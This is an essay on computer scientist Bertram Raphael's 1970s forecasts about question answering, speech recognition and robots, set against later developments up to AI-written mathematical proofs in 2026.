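# Bertram Raphael's 1970s predictions about artificial intelligence and society

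## Bertram Raphael and the sources for his predictions

Bertram Raphael (born 1936) is an American computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a research organisation in Menlo Park, California, from the mid-1960s. He was one of the three inventors of A*, a method for finding the shortest route between two points, and helped lead the team behind Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own actions. In the mid-1970s he also wrote for the general public about what computers would soon be able to do. He thought that programs that could answer typed questions about one narrow subject would probably be in practical use before 1980, that computers would make substantial progress with speech within a few years, and that independent robots were several decades off. His forecasts are useful evidence of what an informed person could have expected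 at the time, because he had built programs of this kind and knew where they failed.

### Career

Raphael studied physics at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and applied mathematics at Brown University, then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supervised his doctorate. His 1964 thesis program, SIR (Semantic Information Retrieval), was an early question-answering system, a program that takes in information and demonstrates understanding by answering questions about it. SIR stored simple English statements as a few basic kinds of relation, including inclusion, part and whole, ownership, number and position in space. Told that John is a boy, that every boy is a person, that a person has two hands and that every hand has five fingers, it deduced that John has ten fingers. The subject made no difference because the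 program reasoned only about the relations. Raphael acknowledged SIR's weakness in an extract from his book in the October 1976 issue of *Computers and People*, writing that each new kind of relation required new and complicated deductive programs and changes to many of the old ones.

Raphael joined SRI full time in April 1965. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of the SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, Nilsson (1984) traces the AI group there to Charles Rosen, who arrived in 1957 and became interested in "learning machines". Nils Nilsson came in 1961, and he and Raphael devised A*, which can search for the shortest route across a network of roads. For each junction *n* it has reached, A* adds the distance travelled so far, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the distance remaining, *h(n)*, such as the straight-line distance. It then continues from the junction with the lowest total,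 *f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* has found the shortest route when the destination itself has the lowest total.

Their colleague Peter Hart contributed the proof, and he tells the story in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*. No reputable journal would take the paper at first, which irritated Raphael so much that he founded a journal of AI. The paper eventually came out in an IEEE journal instead.

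Work on Shakey ran from 1966 to 1972, and Raphael directed it in 1970 and 1971. SRI's *Shakey the Robot* describes the machine as the first mobile robot that could perceive and reason about its surroundings. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum, Hart and Nilsson, 2017) calls it a seminal contribution to AI, though Hart and Nilsson had worked on it.

Raphael was also director of SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center. The dates usually given for this are 1970 to 1973, but he must also have held the post later, because he signed a letter as director that *Computers and People* received on 3 September 1976. He had probably given it up by 1978 or 1979, when Hart supposes that he himself was director, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 2* (2018). Raphael may have had two separate terms, since he spent 1973 and 1974 as a Fulbright lecturer in Vienna. He was running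 a major AI laboratory in the year his book came out, but left AI research soon afterwards. He worked as a research manager at Hewlett-Packard from 1980 to 1990 and then helped his wife run her travel company.

### What AI programs could do in the early 1970s

Most AI programs of the period worked in a restricted domain, a single narrow subject that limited the words a program had to handle and the facts it needed. The first that Raphael considered significant was BASEBALL, from 1960. It could answer questions only about one season of American League games, and it stored the date, place, teams and score of each one. It could work out, for instance, whether every team had played at least once in each park in each month.

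STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964, solved school algebra problems put to it in English. In one of Raphael's examples Mary, who is 24, is twice the age that Ann was at the time when Mary was as old as Ann is today. The program scanned the text for phrases that it could replace with numbers, unknowns or arithmetic operations. With *M* and *A* for the present ages and *k* for the number of years back to the earlier time, it arrived at

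*M = 2(A − k)*, *M − k = A*, *M = 24*

and handed these to an ordinary equation solver. (*k* is 6, so Ann is 18.) STUDENT did this without any conventional analysis of grammar. Its general knowledge, the broad facts about the world that a program needs outside one restricted domain, ran to such items as three feet making a yard.

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, could roughly imitate a psychiatrist in conversation on any topic by turning the typist's own phrases round. Raphael dismissed this as "syntactic trickery". He had much more respect for the program that Terry Winograd completed at MIT in 1971, which controlled a simulated robot arm moving simple objects about a simulated table top. A person could hold a long typed conversation with it about those objects, and it could handle pronouns, sentence fragments and nearly all the ambiguous phrases people typed. Work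 on spoken language was much less advanced. After about twenty years, the best machines for recognising individual words could recognise only about a hundred, and only if engineers had tuned the equipment to the speaker's voice and the speaker pronounced each word carefully and separately.

Raphael judged that none of the language programs was yet powerful enough for general practical use, although some recent ones were "very close". Above all, they lacked general knowledge. In 1965, Ross Quillian had tried to store it as a network in which each word pointed to others. His program could produce the statement that a plant is a live structure, but nobody used the system further. In the autumn of 1970, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert began a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary did not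 have her little lamb for lunch.

### The *Life* article and Minsky's forecast

Papert's remark comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a long article by Darrach in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, then one of the best-known American magazines. (*Life* spelled Shakey's name without the "e".) The article's heading included the phrase "fascinating and fearsome reality". Time Inc. (1970), the magazine's publisher, used "fearsome" but not "fascinating" on the contents page.

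Brad Darrach first visited SRI, where a young scientist typed an instruction for a robot to push a block off a platform. The robot could not get onto the platform, so it found a ramp, pushed it into place, drove up and shoved the block off. Watching this gave Darrach gooseflesh. He then went to see other researchers, including Minsky, who told him that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky said it would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself, reach genius level within a few months and soon have incalculable powers.

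That put the date between 1973 and 1978. When Darrach asked other people in AI about the prediction, many thought it somewhat wishful, and a common answer was "give us 15 years", which meant about 1985. Darrach wrote that they all agreed such a machine would come, but none existed by either date. He also reported that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, regarded talk of autonomous computers as hoopla.

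Minsky may not have intended the figure as a careful estimate. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him not to use anything Minsky wouldn't say three times. This warning came more than twenty years after the *Life* interview, so it proves little about what Minsky believed in 1970. Still, it is a reason not to treat the figure as the settled view of the field.

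Darrach attributed the forecast to Minsky alone, not to Raphael, although the article names both men and Minsky had been Raphael's supervisor. Darrach did not name the people who gave the figure of 15 years. Some of them may have worked at SRI, but nothing shows that Raphael was one of them.

Darrach mentioned Raphael once, writing that Rosen, Nilsson and "Bert Raphael", who had headed the project for the past two years, said the robot was capable of far more sophisticated routines than the one he had watched. The next sentence describes Shakey travelling about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and laying planks across crevices. Darrach did not say whose claim this was, though readers will naturally attribute it to the three men as well. Even in the first statement, he paraphrased them jointly and quoted none of them.

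There are reasons to be cautious about the *Life* article's reporting in general. It gives the British mathematician Alan Turing the first name Ronald, and it describes Shakey as understanding about a hundred words of written English, though Raphael later put the robot's command language at fewer than thirty. At most, the article shows that in 1970 Raphael and his colleagues were willing to talk up their robot to a visiting journalist. The evidence for his own expectations is in what he wrote five and six years later.

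### Raphael's own texts

The main source for Raphael's predictions is his book *The Thinking Computer: Mind Inside Matter* (1976), which explains AI to readers without technical training. W. H. Freeman of San Francisco published the 322-page book in a psychology series. Two magazines printed long extracts.

The earlier extract appeared in *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer hobbyists, and an anthology reprinted it the following year (Raphael 1977, in *The Thinking Computer*). According to an editorial note, the book "will be published early in 1976", so Raphael had written the piece by then. In it he argues against two popular beliefs about the limits of computers and then discusses methods of problem-solving, which makes it the best source for why he thought machines could become intelligent. The article is openly persuasive. Raphael told his readers that he hoped to open their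 minds to the "fascinating prospects for smarter computers", and someone writing with that aim will not dwell on what might go wrong. The article also consists only "largely" of material from the book, according to the note, so he may have written any given sentence for the magazine.

The other extract came from Chapter 6, on natural language, and ran in two parts in the September and October 1976 issues of *Computers and People*. Most of Raphael's dated forecasts about language and speech are in the October part. There he describes the speech systems that "already exist (in 1975)", so a phrase like "within a few years" is best counted from 1975 rather than from the cover date. In the September part, he says the book is partly about the roles that computers would play over the next two decades, or until roughly 1995. The chapter was shortened to fit the magazine, and rows of dots mark the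 cuts.

Edmund Berkeley, the magazine's editor, introduced the extract with an editorial that called the book "a milestone". This is the only known notice from the time, and it is not independent, since Berkeley was recommending a book he was about to excerpt. He also believed that computers can and do think, and wrote that the mounting evidence for this was impossible to ignore.

Raphael wrote the last of the four texts in response to the same editorial. In it, Berkeley had repeated a July 1973 *Boston Globe* report that anyone could put Shakey in an office and tell it to go three doors down the corridor and block a doorway with a box, and that the robot would need no further instruction. Raphael replied in a letter, which *Computers and People* printed in October, that Shakey had never reached that level of competence. He said his laboratory had made "much less progress than various popular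 press reports might suggest" towards an independent robot that could function in a normal human environment, and that responsible scientists thought the idea premature, "probably by at least several decades".

This is the closest thing known to a direct comment by Raphael on the *Life* article. The phrase about press reports could refer to Darrach, but it could equally refer to others, because *The New York Times* had written about Shakey in April 1968 and *National Geographic* ran a picture of it in the same month as *Life*. "Several decades" is also not a direct answer to Minsky's three to eight years. Raphael was writing six years later, after the money for Shakey had run out, and he meant a robot moving freely among people, whereas Minsky meant any machine with average human intelligence. Still, a machine that could grease a car and play office politics would have to move around in a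 normal human environment, and Raphael, who was in charge of Shakey's laboratory, thought that this alone would take until the end of the century or longer. He may have said more about the *Life* article on 24 October 1995, when he joined Rosen, Nilsson, Hart and others at SRI for a public discussion of the robot. Stanford University's *Guide to "Shakey the Robot" [videorecording]* (2010) lists a videotape of the event.

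The letter is especially strong evidence because Raphael had nothing to gain from it. He was telling an admirer that the admiration went too far, whereas in the book and the extracts he was trying to interest people in his field. However, the letter is almost entirely about robots, so it does not establish what he expected of computers in offices, schools or homes.

The evidence for his forecasts thus consists of two extracts and a letter. The book's preface and closing chapter are missing, and these are the parts of a popular book on computers most likely to cover their effect on society. Shakey's history occupies pages 275 to 288, and more than thirty pages follow it, including the index. Raphael may therefore have considered dangers or benefits of computers that the extracts do not mention.

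## Why Raphael thought computers could become intelligent

Raphael attacks two popular beliefs in the *Creative Computing* extract, one of which is the "arithmetic myth" that a computer is nothing but a big, fast arithmetic machine. He points out that any computer's reference manual lists the basic operations its designers wired into it. He estimates that ten or twenty of these resemble arithmetic, such as ADD and DIVIDE, while perhaps one or two hundred do something else, such as MOVE, MATCH, TEST and REWIND TAPE. He concludes that a computer is a general-purpose machine for manipulating symbols.

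The count is weak evidence by itself, since an instruction like REWIND TAPE does not make a computer more intelligent. The better argument is that a number in a computer's memory can stand for anything, including a word, a chess piece or a fact about John's fingers. A program that compares and rearranges numbers can therefore reason about those things too.

The other belief is the "stupid computer myth", that a computer can do only what people tell it to do. Raphael traces it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. It had "no pretensions to originate anything", she wrote, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". (Raphael dates this to 1842, but her notes came out in 1843.)

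Raphael grants that a computer needs a program and, unless a circuit fails, does exactly what the program specifies. But he denies that this limits its intelligence. In his view, it means only that researchers have to work out how to program a computer to be smarter. He asks whether we can tell a computer how to learn, create or invent, and answers "Why not?"

This works as a rebuttal. A child who multiplies two large numbers by the school method follows instructions exactly and gets an answer that the teacher may never have seen. Similarly, a programmer can write a learning program without knowing what it will learn.

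This does not show that such a program is possible. By asking "Why not?", Raphael only challenges sceptics to prove it impossible, and nobody in 1600 could have proved that lead would not turn into gold in a furnace. He also asks how hard you would work at a jigsaw if someone had told you that the pieces could not fit together. That is a good reason to try to write the program, but the attempt may still fail. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), an article in the same anthology as Raphael's, is more careful. It treats the limits of machines as a matter for "research, not dogma", and adds that calling thinking machines possible does not mean that machines with human abilities exist or soon will. Raphael needed working programs to make a positive case, and he spent most of his article on them.

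### The General Problem Solver and STRIPS

Raphael's main example of everyday problem-solving is that of a driver, Mr. Pollack, who runs into a snowstorm on his way to a ski resort and has to put brand-new chains on his tires. One way to find a solution is to search forwards from the present situation. Mr. Pollack could wait for the snow to melt, drive on without chains, go home or get out of the car. If he gets out, he could open the trunk, get back in or jump up and down to keep warm. Even if he makes the most direct choice every time, he ends up lying in the slush with his fingers jammed between the axle housing and the exhaust pipe, trying to work out how the links fasten.

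The General Problem Solver (GPS), a program from Carnegie-Mellon University, instead compared the present state with the goal and looked for the most important difference. Here, the chains are not yet linked around the wheels, so Mr. Pollack first has to understand the linking mechanism, which he can study in the warm, dry car. Next he has to wrap the chains around the wheels so that he can close the links.

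GPS started with a state *S* and a goal *G*. It chose an action *O* that would reduce the main difference between them, and then had two smaller problems to solve: getting from *S* to a state in which *O* was possible, and getting from the result of *O* to *G*. It could split each of these again. Splitting a problem this way can greatly reduce the search. If four actions are available at every step and the solution takes six steps, a forward search may have to try 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. If the right key action divides the task into two halves of three steps each, there are only 4³ + 4³ = 128 sequences to try.

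However, somebody has to know that the linking mechanism matters more than, say, where the car is parked. Raphael supplies this knowledge in the example, but GPS relied on the user to supply it by defining the objects, actions and differences. Raphael admitted that users had very little guidance in doing this and that the program's success depended heavily on their definitions.

STRIPS, which SRI developed around 1969 to control its experimental robot, took over part of this work. It described the world in logical statements and gave every action a standard form: what must be true beforehand, what becomes true afterwards and what stops being true. To go through a doorway, for example, the robot must first be next to it, and afterwards the robot is in the next room and no longer in the first. STRIPS tried to prove from its description of the world that the goal already held. If the proof failed,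 the missing statements were the difference, and the program looked for an action that would make them true. Users no longer had to invent the differences, but, as Raphael acknowledged, they still had to describe each new problem, although STRIPS specified the form of the description. Mr. Pollack would have had to write down the relevant facts about chains, wheels and snow before the program could help him.

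### The problem of general knowledge

Raphael had been working on how to put such facts into a computer since he was a student. In *Computer Representation of Semantic Information*, a memo he wrote at MIT, he called representing meaning a major obstacle for learning machines, mechanical translation and other areas of AI. He complained that people had found various ways to avoid the problem but had done very little to solve it.

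His own attempt was SIR, the program that worked out how many fingers John has. Raphael (1964), in *SIR*, claimed that one could reasonably say it had an ability to "understand". His sample conversation in Computers and People partly supports this. SIR would not accept the sentence "Each person has two hands" until he rephrased it, because "has" can mean either owning something or having it as a part. Later, after establishing that John was a person with hands, it asked for the one missing fact, the number of fingers on a hand. It also rejected a statement that a lamp was just to the left of a table, because a boy was already there.

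But SIR could do this only for the relations Raphael had programmed, and it was hard to add others, such as who was older than whom. According to the abstract of *SIR*, the program was "a first step toward intelligent machine communication", and the next step would be a simpler, more powerful system based on formal logic. Such a system might have needed less programming, but somebody would still have had to supply the facts.

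ELIZA didn't face this difficulty because it had no knowledge at all. Raphael's complaint about it was technical, though its author, Weizenbaum, later objected to parts of AI on moral grounds. When Raphael typed that his only problem was to "get you to carry on a reasonable conversation", ELIZA asked why he said his only problem was to "get I to carry on" a reasonable conversation. It had replaced "you" with "I" without checking whether the word was a subject or an object. Raphael called this sort of thing "syntactic trickery", and it explains how ELIZA could chat about any subject without reasoning about it.

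More grammar did not help much either. In the early 1960s, researchers at Harvard built an English grammar with many thousands of rules, and each new rule could interact with the others in unexpected ways. Raphael recounts in the first part of the Computers and People extract that the system found four grammatical readings of "Time flies like an arrow", including an instruction to measure the speed of flies and a statement that insects called "time-flies" are fond of an arrow. A person immediately picks the right reading by using general knowledge about time, flies and arrows, and Raphael wanted programs to do the same.

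He thought computer vision had suffered from a similar mistake. Many researchers had tried to make recognition easier by showing their computers only plain boxes and wedges. Raphael argued that this may have made it harder, because such objects have few expected sizes or shapes and rarely any surroundings that help to identify them. Context lets a guest guess, without opening it, that a small flat box from an aunt probably contains a tie at Christmas but a pen-and-pencil set at a bar mitzvah. Raphael may have been right about the missing clues, but he gave no experiment that compared blocks with natural scenes, and the straight edges of a block do make its geometry easier to calculate.

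Raphael's remedy was to give computers more knowledge. He called large knowledge bases "essential for any intelligent system" and expected progress from better ways of organising them. He was impressed that Terry Winograd had stored knowledge as procedures, with a small program for each word in the dictionary, and was sure researchers would pursue this idea for years. In all these cases, a programmer would have to put the knowledge, or at least its structure, into the machine.

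### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that this could not work. He had compared AI with alchemy in a 1965 paper, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. An experienced driver does not look up a rule for each bend in the road. If she did, she would need a second rule to tell her when the first applied, a third to tell her when the second applied, and so on. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, are already in a situation that matters to them, and see directly what is relevant. On this view, Mr. Pollack does not have to reject the idea of crawling into the trunk because it never occurs to him.

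Raphael and Dreyfus both thought that context determines what a sentence or a shape means. Raphael regarded context as more knowledge to store, but Dreyfus thought that storing more facts would make matters worse, because the program would then have to search through more facts to find the relevant ones.

Raphael's best available reply comes from his answer to Lovelace. A computer must follow rules, but these could be instructions for adjusting the machine a little after each mistake, rather than rules for the skill itself. After enough practice, it might have a skill that nobody could write down. Similarly, a cyclist's nerve cells obey the laws of physics, but she does not balance by consulting those laws. With this reply, Raphael could keep his claim that computers can become intelligent, but he would have to give up the programmed knowledge bases he was counting on. Dreyfus later took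 learning machines more seriously. In the 1992 edition of his book, he discussed neural networks, which learn from examples, but doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs.

### From programmed to learned knowledge

The AI systems of 2026 learn most of what they know in roughly the way this reply describes. A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what comes next and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. People choose the data and the training method and also train the model to behave in certain ways, but nobody writes a routine for parts and wholes or enters the fact that a hand has five fingers.

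The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that nobody had to build self-reference into current AI systems, which outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks. Their ability to discuss themselves "popped out as a byproduct", although many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had expected self-reference to be the secret of intelligence. Aaronson is writing about only this ability, but current systems also acquired part-whole reasoning without anyone building it in, whereas Raphael had to program it into SIR by hand.

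A computer running one of these models mostly multiplies and adds, so today's most capable AI is closer to the big, fast arithmetic machine of the myth than anything Raphael described. Yet in 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. He quotes the passage in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs on its own within five years. Raphael was right that a computer's basic operations do not limit what it can think about, but he did not need to worry about how many of them were arithmetic.

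Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written knowledge. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, the best-known attempt to build a general store of such knowledge, began in 1984 and collected common-sense facts for decades without achieving anything like the range of a language model. Dreyfus's claim that general competence requires a body and human needs looks much weaker now, at least for work that people do with words and symbols.

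### VP ≠ VNP and Lovelace's claim

Lovelace's remark about originating things is hard to test with conversation or essays, because a sceptic can always say the machine is repeating something from its training data. A proof nobody had found before is a better test. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979.

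The determinant and the permanent are two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For an *n × n* table, both are sums of the same *n!* products, except that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant quickly. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, even if the calculation reuses intermediate results.

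Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant *c*. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *nᵏ*, which equals 2^(*k* log *n*), because (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows *k* log *n* for every *k*. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, so it is slightly weaker.

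The theorem also shows the flaw in arguing that something is possible by asking "Why not?" For 47 years nobody could prove that a fast method for computing the permanent was impossible, but anyone who concluded from this that one probably existed would have been wrong.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the proof and wrote the paper, while researchers helped improve the presentation. People at Anthropic chose the problem, or at least wanted it solved. In Lovelace's terms, they knew how to order a computer to learn mathematics and attempt a proof, but they could not have told it how to find this one.

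Claude's proof was original by the standard we apply to people, although a defender of Lovelace could reply that its ingredients were old. The proof splits into two cases, and one of them ends in a diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson calls this "the oldest trick in the book". But Fortnow notes that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although the best-known research programme on the problem relied on it. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese news report. Mathematicians also build new proofs largely from old methods, and we still call their work original.

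Other results from 2026 support this. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a particular function. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude failed but unexpectedly made progress on a related question that nobody had asked it to work on. It raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. In messages included in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

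The unique games proof was one of 372 solutions to major open problems in that release, but Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it. He also still believes that AI will not come up on its own with the new techniques needed for P versus NP, the more famous problem whose algebraic counterpart is VP ≠ VNP. He may be right, though he has been surprised before and says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. But Lovelace claimed that the machine could not originate *anything*, and a single original proof is enough to refute that.

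Raphael's conclusion has therefore held up much better than the method he expected. Hand-written logic still had one important role in the VP ≠ VNP work. Both companies published their proofs with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Anthropic's version runs to about 73,000 lines. Claude had learned how to find and write the proof, but Lean checked it by manipulating symbols according to rules that people had written, like the programs Raphael knew.

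## Raphael's forecasts for language, speech and robots, and what followed

### Question answering

In the October part of the Computers and People extract, Raphael lists four things an ideal question-answering system should do. It should accept facts and questions, and reply to them, in ordinary English. It should remember at least thousands of elementary facts and use them efficiently. It should work out the logical consequences of those facts, and do all this in conversation, without frustrating delays. No program yet did all four, but he thought various programs had achieved "a significant degree of success" at each separately.

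Raphael thought it likely that the first practical systems would be in use before 1980 and would work in restricted domains, like the experimental ones. Researchers had already written such programs for calculus, chemistry, airline schedules, South American geography and baseball, and others could draw on their experience to write one for a new subject. He judged that Winograd's program already handled English well enough for practical use in any restricted domain.

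This forecast was right. LUNAR let geologists ask about the chemistry of the Apollo moon rocks. It answered 78% of their questions at a conference in 1971, but it remained a prototype. At SRI, Gary Hendrix's LIFER, also experimental, let people question a naval database about ships. The clearest case of practical use is ROBOT, which Larry Harris developed at Dartmouth College for companies that wanted to question their own records in English. In 1979 he described twelve commercial applications at the main international AI conference. These were few, but Raphael had predicted only that the first practical systems would exist.

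He also made the much bolder forecast that "in the next few years" we should begin to see the four abilities "combined and improved" to produce the first true, complete question-answering systems. He used "complete" to mean without the restrictions that made the existing programs possible.

The separate successes did not combine into a complete system. BASEBALL, SIR and Winograd's program each did one thing well by giving up something that such a system would need, such as a free choice of subject or an easy way to add new kinds of fact. Raphael came close to saying this when he noted that designers tailored restricted-domain systems so carefully to one task that the systems were difficult to transfer to another. He counted on research into general knowledge to overcome this problem, but it did not do so for decades.

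CHAT-80, which David Warren and Fernando Pereira built at Edinburgh around 1980, shows how far the older methods could go. Asked which Mediterranean country had a neighbour that bordered a country more populous than India, it could work out that the answer was Turkey, because Turkey bordered the Soviet Union, which bordered China. But CHAT-80 covered only geography and did not accept new facts in English. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, covered almost any subject but mostly found answers and did little deduction.

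ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was probably the first program that could plausibly be said to have all four abilities. GPT-4, released the following March, was much better at deduction. Raphael's "few years" therefore became nearly fifty. One could say in his defense that he only expected us to *begin* to see the abilities combined, but he also expected complete systems to result.

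### Speech

Raphael found talking more natural than typing, and he pointed out that virtually every home and office had a telephone while few had a teletypewriter. To introduce the problem of speech recognition, he described the "watermelon box", which an acoustics engineer had built more than twenty years earlier. It had a microphone in front and a red light on top that flashed whenever anybody nearby said "watermelon". The box only had to detect four particular vowel sounds, evenly spaced and in the right order, because "watermelon" seemed to be the only English word with that pattern. But people commonly use about 10,000 words in conversation, few of the others are as distinctive, and larger versions of the box had recognized no more than about a hundred.

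He argued that people aren't very good at recognising isolated words either. Telephone operators said "n-eye-un" because listeners confused "nine" with "five". At a noisy party you can usually follow a conversation without catching every word, but you may well miss a stranger's name, because nothing in the conversation helps you guess it. Raphael concluded that getting the gist of a conversation might be easier for a computer than recognising a long list of separate words. The computer should start from the clearest part of an utterance, use grammar, subject matter and the situation to predict the neighbouring words, and check these predictions against the sound.

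A chess program at Carnegie-Mellon University took this use of context too far. When a player said "Pawn to queen four", the program could not reliably distinguish "queen" from "king", so it recorded the king move because it rated that move higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the sound favoured "queen" by 55% to 45%, but the program gave the king move a probability of 80% and the queen move 20%. "Queen" then scores 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 and "king" scores 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the context outweighs the sound. The program's mistake was to use its own evaluation of the position as context, when it should have estimated what this player was likely to say, including bad moves.

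Raj Reddy, who led speech research at Carnegie-Mellon, gives results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* for Hearsay-I, the university's system that played spoken chess. With careful training on the chess task, the system got 7% of words and 21% of sentences wrong, but over a wide range of tasks it got 45% of words and 69% of sentences wrong.

Raphael still called the outlook for significant speech understanding within a few years "extremely promising". He based this on a research programme funded by the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In 1971 a group of scientists had proposed its target, a system that within five years would accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary for a constrained task, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Raphael gave the target date as the late 1970s. By 1975 some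 systems had vocabularies of more than a hundred words, and he thought these could grow to a thousand without major new technical difficulties.

Raphael had ties to some of the work he described. One of the systems was a joint effort of SRI and another California laboratory. In *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, a lecture for a symposium in Tokyo, Raphael (1972) mentions that a speech project had just started at SRI.

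Even so, he was right. Reddy's group first demonstrated a system called Harpy in September 1976, a month before the magazine printed Raphael's forecast. Harpy retrieved documents in response to spoken requests, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and misinterpreted 5% of sentences. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the summary report of the programme's steering committee, gives a sentence accuracy of 91% for five speakers. The two figures are compatible because Harpy could get a word wrong and still retrieve the right document. Reddy noted with some pride that this was one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time.

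Harpy worked somewhat differently than Raphael had expected. Its designers compiled the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one network in advance. As speech came in, the program followed many paths through the network at once, and at each step it kept only the best path and those nearly as good. The grammar allowed only about 33 words on average at any point, so Harpy did not have to consider all 1,011.

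Hearsay-II, from the same laboratory, was closer to Raphael's description. Its separate programs for different kinds of knowledge proposed and tested guesses about the utterance. It misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one, and it ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy. The other contractors did worse. In the final tests, the system from SRI's partner, the System Development Corporation, understood 24% of sentences. Context was as important as Raphael thought, but it worked best as a strict limit on what the user could say.

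The programme's organisers hoped that their 1,000-word system would be the prototype for useful, economically practical systems in the 1980s. Raphael reported this aim but did not quite adopt it as his own forecast. Harpy was far from meeting the aim because it cost $5 per sentence and used sound patterns fitted to particular speakers. On strings of spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when one set of patterns was used for twenty speakers, and telephone input raised the rate to as much as 11%. The telephone result was a problem because Raphael saw the telephone as the main attraction of speech.

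The cost soon fell. In *Words into action II*, Reddy (1980) reported that Harpy recognised 98% of words on a low-cost minicomputer, but he still described the system as experimental. Recognising speech from any speaker took longer. Reddy wrote in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* that Sphinx, which his university demonstrated in 1987, was the first system that could accurately recognise any speaker's continuous speech from a large vocabulary. In the 1980s, businesses could buy machines that recognised words spoken separately, but not one that could hold the kind of conversation envisaged in the programme.

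One of the first great commercial successes in speech recognition was closer to a watermelon box. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T introduced a system that recognized five words or phrases, such as "collect" and "operator", and it soon handled more than a billion calls a year. Speech understanding reached a mass audience in 2011, when Apple put Siri, which began as an SRI project, on its phones. The laboratory forecast was accurate, but practical systems of the intended kind came well after the 1980s.

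### Robots

Raphael was much more cautious about robots, and he explained why in a letter in Computers and People. Even at its best, Shakey could function only in what he called a "play-pen" of walls, doorways and a few simply shaped wooden blocks. The SRI team had to paint the baseboards carefully so that the robot could see where the walls met the floor. Shakey had about a dozen built-in actions, such as TURN, PUSH and CLIMB-RAMP, which its planning programs could combine. It accepted only perfectly typed commands.

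His 1972 lecture describes how hard it had been to get this far. The first version of Shakey, from 1969, turned a plan directly into movements and never checked whether a step had worked. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step plan succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The second version checked its progress after each step and could change the plan or ask a person for help. If it bumped into an unknown object, it could back up, add the object to its map and plan a way round.

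Nothing moved in Shakey's world except Shakey and the things it pushed. Some simple errands were also difficult to express, because STRIPS, its planning program, needed a description of the desired end state, and "go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway" describes a series of actions. Raphael nevertheless told his audience that SRI planned to begin work "very soon" on surroundings that changed without the robot's knowledge. He also thought that industry could very quickly build more valuable machines by giving its existing robot arms a little perception and decision-making. The project lost its funding that year, so his team never tried most of these plans on Shakey.

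In the 1976 letter he imagined what Shakey would have become by then if its funding had continued. It would have been smaller and steadier, with one or two arms, better sensors, small onboard computers and the ability to understand simple spoken commands. It could have wandered down office hallways, perhaps used the elevator and, with some human help, fetched supplies or delivered mail. But it could not have handled ordinary office clutter or rearranged furniture. It would often have misunderstood anyone except a specialist and needed exclusive use of a million-dollar computer for long periods.

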